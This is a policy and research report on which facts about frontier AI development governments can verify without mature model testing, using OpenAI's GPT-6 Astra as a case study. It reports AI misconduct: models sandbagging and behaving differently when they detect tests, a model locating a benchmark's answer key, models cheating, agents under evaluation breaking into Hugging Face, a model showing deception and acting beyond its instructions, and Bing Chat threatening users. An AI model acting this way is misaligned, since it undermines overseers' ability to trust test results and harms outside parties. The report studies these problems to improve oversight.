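# Which facts about frontier AI development can be reported without mature evaluation science

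## What governments ask about frontier AI, and which answers need a model test

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. Governments want to know early what they are building, because a new model can give attackers new methods and public agencies need time to respond. Officials can answer some of their questions without testing a model. For example, they can visit a data center to confirm its location and check a payroll to see how many people work on its security. But finding out whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon requires experiments on the model, and the methods for such experiments are still immature.

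### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the usual design of an AI model as layers of simple processing units, with a number for the strength of each connection between units. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights from data. In its main stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). In post-training, the developer then refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones.

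"Compute" means computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.) The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, according to a summary of the same assessment in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

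An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), a red-team exercise in which people try to provoke harmful behavior, or a comparison with human performance.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, often before the public has access to it or knows it exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use does not produce the user reports, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release. A regulator therefore learns of internal use only when the company chooses to disclose it.

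### One model from site to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Outsiders can reconstruct much of its history, though not all of it.

*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements, tracks the construction of a data center campus in Abilene, Texas. Land clearing began on May 31, 2024, and the first building was fully running around September 26, 2025. Epoch AI estimates that by late May 2026, four buildings were drawing 412 megawatts and held the equivalent of 509,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI named Abilene as the place where it trained an earlier model, GPT-5.5. The company was less specific about GPT-6 Astra, describing its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its "Stargate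 site in Texas", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That site is probably Abilene, but this is an inference.

Less is public about the training itself. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its tests. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no compute figure, start or end date, or location.

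OpenAI was already using Astra by August 1, when the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company had set "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" on ten mathematical problems that had resisted progress for a decade or more. Six days later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability, the level in its own risk framework at which a model can attack many well-protected systems without human help. The company told the US government that it would delay the release, and it did so voluntarily, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

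On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on August 28 and had decided by September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organizations and planned to give paying users access over the following days, according to *GPT-6 Astra*.

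The stages overlap, then. OpenAI had Astra solving mathematical problems before its tests showed how well the model could attack computers.

### The dividing test

This report sorts what a government might hear about a frontier model into three categories. An evaluation-independent fact is a statement that an outsider with access to records or sites could confirm without running or interpreting a test of a model. A test-dependent disclosure is a statement whose value depends on how well somebody tested the model. A mixed disclosure has a part that can be checked without a test and a part that needs testing or judgment. These definitions assume access to records or sites, even if no government can get that access today. Laws in the European Union, California and New York already call for both facts and test results.

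Suppose a developer sends a government the eleven statements below. The developer is fictional, but several of the statements are based on a list in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) of things companies could share before a training run begins.

| Statement in the invented report | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "We used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model." | Evaluation-independent | Chip counts, job logs, power records |
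| "Training began on March 9." | Evaluation-independent | Job logs from the computing cluster |
| "The run took place at our Ohio site." | Evaluation-independent | Lease, network records, a visit |
| "Forty people work full time on security." | Evaluation-independent | Payroll and job descriptions |
| "Our staff have used the model since July 14." | Evaluation-independent | Access logs |
| "On August 2 an AI agent left its test environment and entered another company's server." | Evaluation-independent | Server logs at both companies |
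| "Our protection of the weights resists theft by criminal groups." | Mixed | Inspection for the arrangements; a trial break-in or expert judgment for the resistance |
| "A filter blocks requests for help with weapons." | Mixed | Software records for the filter; attempts to get past it for the blocking |
| "We expect our next model to reach the second-highest level on our risk scale." | Mixed | Dated planning papers for the forecast; tests of the finished model for its accuracy |
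| "The model solved 71% of the tasks on a software benchmark." | Test-dependent | Knowledge of how the company ran the test and what the tasks measure |
| "The model does not help novices make weapons." | Test-dependent | Trials with novices, with and without the model |

The benchmark line shows why the question includes the word "interpreting". An auditor could confirm from files that the company ran the test and that the model scored 71%, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had seen the tasks during training. OpenAI had this worry about Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39% on a new version built from flaws that had become public only in the previous three months. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks, and a records check cannot show how much.

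The line about theft also needs a test, but of the company's defenses rather than the model. It counts as mixed because an inspector who has seen every lock and access list still has to judge what a criminal group could do.

### Mixed disclosures

Safeguards are the most common topic on which some answers need a model test and others don't. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose asking developers which safety measures are in place for models in internal use and, as a separate item, how they have stress-tested those measures. One of their examples is whether staff have tried to get the model to consistently fool its monitors.

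Checking whether a safeguard exists does not show that it works. It is still useful, because it can reveal without any model test that the safeguard is missing or covers only part of the activity. For example, an outsider with the right records could have found the gap that OpenAI acknowledged in August: its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every training run and model use that involved tools.

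Planning documents can prove what level of capability a company expected and when it wrote that expectation down, but not that the expectation is right. Belfield concedes that predicting capability from inputs is "not an exact science". He suggests checking instead whether the planned duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability fit together, as they should, because research on scaling has found regular relations between the size of a training run and the model's performance. A mismatch gives officials a reason to ask more questions, but a match is weaker evidence because a company's plans could be consistent and its forecast still wrong.

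An incident report records an event that logs can confirm, so it is not a test result, even though the incident often happens during a test. Its weakness is that it can come late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it with the break-in on July 20 and went public on July 21. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that the company did not know for a week. No reporting duty could have informed a government before OpenAI knew, unless Hugging Face had raised the alarm first. Such a report helps governments prepare for the next incident.

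### Why a confirmed fact may say little about danger

An inspector could verify the first five lines of the invented report and still not know what the model can do. For years, training compute was a fair guide to capability, since most progress came from larger runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, when a model works through a problem in many steps before answering. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes training compute an even less reliable guide. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can spread dangerous abilities to developers whose training runs would never draw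 attention.

The same facts can also fit two very different models. For their own research, companies often keep versions that comply with any request, which Kwon and Casper describe as "helpful-only". Such a version may share its site, training dates and nearly all its training compute with the public model, but it will answer questions that the public model refuses.

Other records can come closer than a FLOP total to what a government wants to know. One is compute allocation, which is how a company divides its computing power among research, training, safety work and serving customers. Charnock and colleagues argue that a shift of compute and staff towards internal use can signal how fast a company is automating its own research, though such a shift is still only a sign of risk and doesn't measure it.

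### Four questions about any fact

A fact's usefulness to a government depends on how early officials can learn it, who can check it, how wrong it can be, and what decision it supports.

Earliness means lead time, the time between a government learning a fact and the event it needs to prepare for, which is not always the public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) describes a voluntary framework, set up by the White House, that gives it up to 30 days to review a model before release. OpenAI was already using Astra by August 4, 30 days before its release. Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the April 7 date on its *System Card* (2026) for the model. A review tied to release can therefore begin before the public gets a model but after its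 developer has started using it.

The answers differ just as much in who can check them. Anyone who buys satellite images can watch a construction site. Checking job logs and payrolls requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand them. Checking whether a model helps novices build weapons requires access to the model and people skilled enough to test it.

Some errors have a known size, such as a wrong date for when a data center began running. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete from above on March 24, 2026, but an April statement by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that they were not yet running. Epoch AI settled on late May as the start date, so a government relying on the image alone would have been about two months off. A failed model evaluation can produce a worse error, of unknown size, by reporting a dangerous model as safe. The testers may have put too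 little work into elicitation, the prompts, tools and further training that bring out a model's best performance. Or the model may show evaluation awareness, an ability to tell that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) selects information for reporting by whether it helps someone decide on a technical, organizational or policy response. By that standard, a fact can be useful even if it isn't evidence about danger. A government testing institute can use the expected end date of a training run to plan when staff need to be free, and a cyber agency can use the location of a cluster to protect it from spies and saboteurs. Neither fact is grounds for holding a model back. OpenAI delayed Astra because of test results, and a government that wanted to order such a delay would need similar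 evidence.

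## Experiments on model tests: how far developers' results can be trusted

### From a test to a claim about risk

When a developer tells a government that its new model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help, that claim rests on six steps. The developer chose tasks to stand in for a real attack, such as breaking into a practice network. It did some elicitation, giving the model tools and instructions. It scored the attempts and compared the scores with human performance, because "12 of 20 tasks" means little without knowing whether each task takes a professional ten minutes or a week. It then compared the result with a threshold, usually one from its own safety framework, and someone judged which side the model fell on.

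A mistake at any of these steps carries over into the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the overall problem that tests before release often fail to predict what a model does in real use. Some benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named after, and others measure it but are a poor guide to what happens once real people use the model. No set of tests can cover every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request.

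### Tasks that stand in for something else

Developers can rarely test the exact thing they worry about. For example, they cannot let a model attack a working hospital to see whether it succeeds. They use substitutes instead, and each one leaves something out. Multiple-choice questions are a common substitute, but a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut and get a score that overstates its ability.

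Benchmarks can miss a substantial rise in a model's errors. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. Such a collection of cases can establish that the problem occurs in several fields, but not how common it is.

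A score can also be too high because the model's training data included the tasks or their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's drop on the newer version of ExploitBench.

Removing test questions from the training data does not solve the whole problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The questions were extremely specific and had many conditions, as benchmark questions tend to. The model inferred that it was being tested, guessed which test it was, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore reflected both its research skill and its ability to find the answer key.

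### Elicitation and the number of tries

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on how testers run them. The simplest example is the number of attempts they allow. If a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Testers could honestly describe this model as weak if they allow one attempt or strong if they allow ten. For a cyberattack, the higher figure may be the relevant one, because an attacker can often try again.

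Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and work through a long task. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists its research on how the choice of scaffold affects its measurements. Testers also choose the compute budget for each attempt, and the wording of prompts affects results too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found a gap of 24 percentage points on its grading scale between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways.

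A developer and an outside tester can report different scores even when neither has made an error. If a company reports 71% and a government institute gets 58%, the institute may have used fewer attempts, a weaker scaffold or less compute, or the company may have tuned its scaffold to that benchmark. Readers cannot tell which from the two percentages alone.

A test's settings are easier to check than the meaning of its score. An official can use logs to confirm how many attempts the developer allowed, how much compute each attempt used and which tools the model had, all without mature evaluation science. With these facts, the official can at least see whether a low score came from a serious effort, but can't rule out that a better method was available.

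### Models that behave differently in a test

Elicitation assumes that the testers' skill limits the model's performance. A model can also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experiments have produced this behavior. Sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score lets a release go ahead.

Testers have started to check whether models underperform on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used an automated reviewer to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the model was probably not underperforming on purpose but had cheated in many cases. METR also asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers raised its confidence that the measurements were not misleading. METR's conclusion therefore relied partly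 on OpenAI's own statements and partly on the written reasoning being a fair record of how the model reached its answers.

To sandbag strategically, a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use, and there is now a fair amount of evidence that models often can. The figures below, which Vishwarupe and colleagues collected from Anthropic's publications, use two kinds of evidence. One is a model's written remark that it seems to be in a test. The other comes from reading the model's internal activity, which can reveal signs that it recognizes a test without saying so.

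| Setting | Evidence | Share showing recognition |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Internal activity | About 26% of problems |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | Internal activity | 16% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai, with users' consent | Internal activity | Under 1% |
| One alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 | Written remarks | About 9% of transcripts |

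The informative comparison is between the first two rows and the third, because a technique that flagged recognition at random would flag real conversations as often as tests. The paper also concludes that silent recognition is much more common than spoken recognition, but that comparison is less direct because the 9% comes from a different test.

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes the model's behavior. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research examined this effect in work on scheming, meaning covert action against the wishes of a model's developers or users. Covert behavior increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they added such reasoning. They had also trained models to scheme less, which reduced covert behavior but made the models better at recognizing tests. Some of the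 apparent improvement may therefore have come from models that behaved well because they had noticed the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this into a quantity, the evaluation differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a behavior occurs in test-like conditions, P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use, and the differential is P_T − P_D. In a worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the test result appears to support it.

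They also prove that an average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like conditions. One model might always behave well in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. Over an even mix of conditions, each scores 50%. More runs would not distinguish them, so the tester has to report a separate score for each condition.

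This is hard to do for the gravest risks, because a tester needs examples of ordinary use for comparison and some tasks have none. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two sources of a model's awareness that it is being tested: the test environment and the task itself. A tester can fix the first by making a fake computer system more convincing. The second may be unavoidable, since a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it gets a high-stakes task that nobody is likely to give an AI yet. The study adds that this need not ruin the result if the model will face the same tasks in real use, because it will have the same suspicions there.

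METR states that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested and that they behave better during tests. It is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy, but says it is unclear whether they will be feasible.

### Scoring

Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, and it works well when a computer can check the answer, but it can measure the wrong thing. METR reported in March 2026, in a note in its progress report, that maintainers would not merge many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench into the real project. Cheating is another source of error, because an automatic scorer counts it as a success unless somebody reads the transcript.

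People have to score work that a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, which also makes these abilities the easiest to test. Automatically scored tasks may therefore make a model look more capable overall than it is.

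### Comparison with people

METR's best-known measure rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. They estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time and called it the 50% time horizon. In March 2025 it was about an hour for the best models.

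The measure needs tasks that the best models still fail. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test is saturated, and the results can show that the model is above some level but not how far above. Most of the tasks used for the original measure took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released a version with more long tasks, and by the end of the winter it was nearly saturated too.

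*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The human completion times for long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January version that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. Having two experts complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

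METR published its latest measurements, which use new and harder tasks, on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. At this pace, a new test with tasks up to four times the current time horizon would last two doublings, or a little over seven months, before the best models caught up.

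The trend seems solid enough for a government to rely on. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case even the doubling time could be off.

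A larger disagreement concerns work outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. These ratios show how widely two reasonable estimates of how long a task a model can do may differ. They are not a measure of METR's error, because Naam starts from an extrapolation rather than from METR's direct results, and the companies' figures cover messier work.

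METR has tried to close that gap by running experiments with real workers. In a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers, AI models from early 2025 slowed the developers down. A follow-up suggests that newer models speed them up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

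### Thresholds and judgment

Even perfect measurements would leave a decision to make. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed whether its models were automating AI research to a dangerous degree. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

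The two parties had much of the same evidence and agreed about the danger, but they disagreed about whether the models had reached Anthropic's own threshold. This kind of disagreement matters because it affects when extra precautions start, and an early warning threshold is useful only if models reach it before the danger arrives. A government told only that "the model is below our threshold" would not learn that a well-informed reader could disagree.

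Outside reviewers also cannot always show the reasons for their conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. In a companion study of research speed, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Why finding an ability counts for more than not finding it

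A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that it can do so, since there are few ways to get that result by accident. A failure can have many possible reasons besides lack of ability, such as poor tools, testers stopping too early, or the model holding back.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Call the chance that a test finds an ability that is there d, and the chance that it "finds" one that is not there f. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. After a test that finds nothing, the probability that the model has it anyway is

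p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With invented values of p = 50%, d = 60% and f = 1%, a positive result raises the probability from 50% to 98%, while a negative result lowers it only to 29%. If better testers raised d to 95%, a negative result would lower the probability to about 5%. A negative result can therefore be strong evidence, but only from a test known to catch most cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviors.

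Vishwarupe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting safety claims. If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, a claim that it can do X under the tested conditions still holds, because testers observed it doing X, but a claim that it does X less than 10% of the time in real use may not. Deception and sandbagging are the behaviors a model would have the most incentive to hide from a tester.

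There are exceptions in both directions. On BrowseComp, a high score did not establish the ability the test was meant to measure, so someone has to read the transcripts of positive results too. A negative result is stronger evidence when the test makes the behavior more likely than real use would. If testers remove a model's safeguards, give it generous tools and still can't get it to help with an attack, ordinary users probably won't succeed either.

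The difference also explains the wording of many company announcements. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI used the same wording about Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026. "We could not rule it out" describes the limits of a test. It leads to caution only if the company has decided in advance to act when its tests cannot rule something out.

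### Decisions that tests have changed

The tests still have some value. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of September 28 that the company was scrapping the release over concerns its researchers had raised in internal testing. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking first.

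The testers looked for bad behavior and found it. If anything, evaluation awareness makes this finding more worrying, because a model that can recognize tests had a chance to behave better in them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the opposite result, and a developer that reports a failure and gives up a launch is easier to believe than one that reports a pass.

The case is less informative about models that pass. OpenAI chose the tests, set the bar and decided that the model "didn't quite meet" it. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how far below the bar the model was, or whether an earlier release had come close to it. Shelving a release also doesn't determine what happens to the model inside the company, although Jain said OpenAI wants its model development to be safe there too.

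### What a mature science would add

In older safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a measurable reliability target. AI tests would benefit most from known error rates. Researchers could give testers a set of models, some with a hidden ability, and count how many of those the testers catch. This would give an estimate of d in the calculation above. The estimate would apply only to abilities and hiding methods similar to those in the trial, but even a rough figure would help officials judge how far to trust a clean result.

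Part of the error in tests of how a model tends to behave is sampling error. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior under the same conditions could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a million such requests would produce 10,000 incidents. Evaluation awareness adds another source of error, because a model that can tell it is being tested is not under the same conditions as in real use.

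A second problem is the lack of independent replication. Outsiders can repeat a benchmark run on a public model, but leading companies have more capable systems internally, and a rival laboratory cannot simply build a copy to check the result. Repeating a test on the original system requires the developer's permission and enough detail about the test settings, which companies do not always publish.

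Another question is whether a test score predicts anything about real use. A medical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a sense of the scale needed to answer it. Models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Such evidence is hard to get before release because it comes from later use.

### How late test results arrive

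Developers can test snapshots of a model during training, but post-training and better tools may add abilities later, so an early negative result can go out of date before the model is finished. The most informative tests therefore come near the end, when staff may already be using the model and thieves could already copy its weights. News of GPT-6.1 Astra's failure became public on September 28, and its release was planned for October. That gave the public at most about five weeks' notice before the planned release, and no advance notice of anything the model did inside OpenAI before its tests.

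Outside tests tend to come even later. METR's November measurements cover public models. Its review of Anthropic's risk report came out on November 5, 113 days after the July 15 date of the models it covered. Time horizons double every 3.6 months, so that delay is long enough for them to roughly double. Anthropic and METR knew their conclusions before the public did. A government could have known them early too, but it would have needed an arrangement with the company.

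Lack of access also limits who can check a result. To review Anthropic's assessment, METR needed the private report and other internal data. To judge whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, it needed the model's reasoning and answers from OpenAI. An official without such access can ask for logs to confirm that a test took place and how the developer ran it, but must mostly trust the developer about what the result means.

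The possible error in time horizon results is fairly well understood. The trend is stable, and outsiders can quantify the uncertainty in the level. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability usually comes with no such estimate. Officials can still act on a finding that a model has a dangerous ability by asking for a delay, restricting access or warning the operators of vulnerable systems, but a finding that it lacks one gives them much weaker grounds to relax. Neither finding is available in the months when an agency would have to hire testers or secure a data center for the next model.

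## Policy proposals: what should be reported, to whom and when

Well before anyone could test AI models reliably, researchers began proposing that governments collect plain facts about their development. The proposals cover some of the same facts but differ on where those facts should come from, who should see them and when.

### From watching the field to asking companies

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments unprepared because no agency was measuring AI continuously. Governments convened experts when a problem came up, which was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted public agencies to continuously track research, benchmarks and products, along with inputs such as computing costs, data and funding. They suggested that inputs may sometimes give an earlier warning than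 performance does. One of their examples was computer vision, where companies had gone from training on millions of images to billions.

They did not want agencies to look inside companies. Apart from confidential exchanges about security threats, a government would see roughly what an ordinary customer sees, and it would estimate compute from research papers. This works badly for a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose system card gives no compute figure. Under later proposals, governments would therefore ask the companies directly, and several laws have since adopted parts of these proposals.

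*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes requiring developers to register any model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the new standard. Developers would confidentially report the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government, but would not hand over the weights or data files. The law would also forbid anyone, including customers, to use an unregistered model. Penalties for deceptive reports would include removal from the registry, which would take the model off the market because no one could legally use it.

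One weakness is that the threshold depends partly on capability, so deciding who must register could itself require a test. A threshold in FLOP avoids this. European chemical law similarly uses a quantity, requiring suppliers to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in detail. The proposed registry would record the model's size, the compute and hardware used, the amount and origin of the training data, and a description of security standards. Most of this can be reported without evaluating the model, although the registry would also include the results of the developer's own tests. Developers would not need to obtain a license or meet a safety standard.

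Kolt and colleagues use other industries as precedents for their reporting proposal. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, left out general-purpose models. Kolt and colleagues' list of what to report includes training runs that have not started.

### Rules that produce evidence

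*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. When nobody can measure a model's danger well, the weak evidence of harm can be a reason to postpone a ban, but not to postpone process rules, since these help produce the missing evidence.

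They also argue that governments won't get the evidence just by waiting, because companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later read the document.

Casper and colleagues criticize Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, but the two groups disagree less than it seems. Bommasani and co-authors ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and a duty to report a training run commits a government to very little. They also call for a registry and incident reports themselves.

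Not all process rules concern plain facts. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation, which include registering models and documenting the location of computing clusters, but also internal risk assessments. A company can meet a duty to assess its own risks by running a weak test, which gives the government little evidence. A false cluster location is much easier to catch than a weak test, so the argument Casper and colleagues make is strongest for facts that don't depend on evaluations.

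### What a company could report before training

Belfield proposes moving reporting to before the training run begins. The table sorts the eight items on his list by the dividing test and shows who he thinks should see each one. For several items, he only describes what companies and the public stand to lose or gain.

| Item | Kind | What a records check leaves open | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
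| Expected start and end of training | Evaluation-independent | Later changes of plan | Undecided: schools and job centers could prepare, but rivals could guess release dates |
| Expected compute | Evaluation-independent | Later changes of plan | Undecided: the figure hints at costs |
| Training data, including any biological sequences and steps against poisoning (planting harmful data) | Mixed | Whether the steps against poisoning work | Undecided: companies guard their data |
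| Expected capability level, and whether it approaches a risk threshold | Mixed | Whether the forecast is right | Undecided |
| Plan for monitoring capabilities and risks during training | Mixed | Whether the monitoring would catch a surprise | Public, unless it exposes weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and computing power of the cluster | Evaluation-independent | Very little | Public where safe, otherwise government |
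| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Mixed | Whether it would stop an attack | Brief public assurance, details to government |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Evaluation-independent | How good the tests will be | Public |

Four items are evaluation-independent and four are mixed. None is purely test-dependent, because before training there is no model to test.

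The last row is about testing, but it counts as evaluation-independent because contracts and schedules show whether the company hired outside testers and whether they will get two days or two months. An official can see that two days is too short without a mature science of evaluation.

A report like this needs updating when plans change. OpenAI, for example, would have needed to update such a report in August, when it put its largest planned run on hold. Belfield also suggests comparing the plan with what happened, for instance by checking whether the testers named in advance did the work.

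### The cross-check

Belfield's cross-check relies on the links between four of these figures: compute, duration, dataset size and expected capability. Suppose a developer announces a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and in practice reaches 40% of it. The run should then last

3 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 7.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 87 days. If the developer's start and end dates are only 30 days apart, the cluster can supply about a third of the announced compute. An official could then ask whether the company is using a second site.

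Dataset size can be checked against compute using the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per model weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 50 trillion tokens therefore implies a model with about a trillion weights. Belfield's list does not include the number of weights, so this part of the check is loose, but McKernon and colleagues would include that number in their registry. A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation, such as a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

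The link to capability is the weakest, because scaling research does not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

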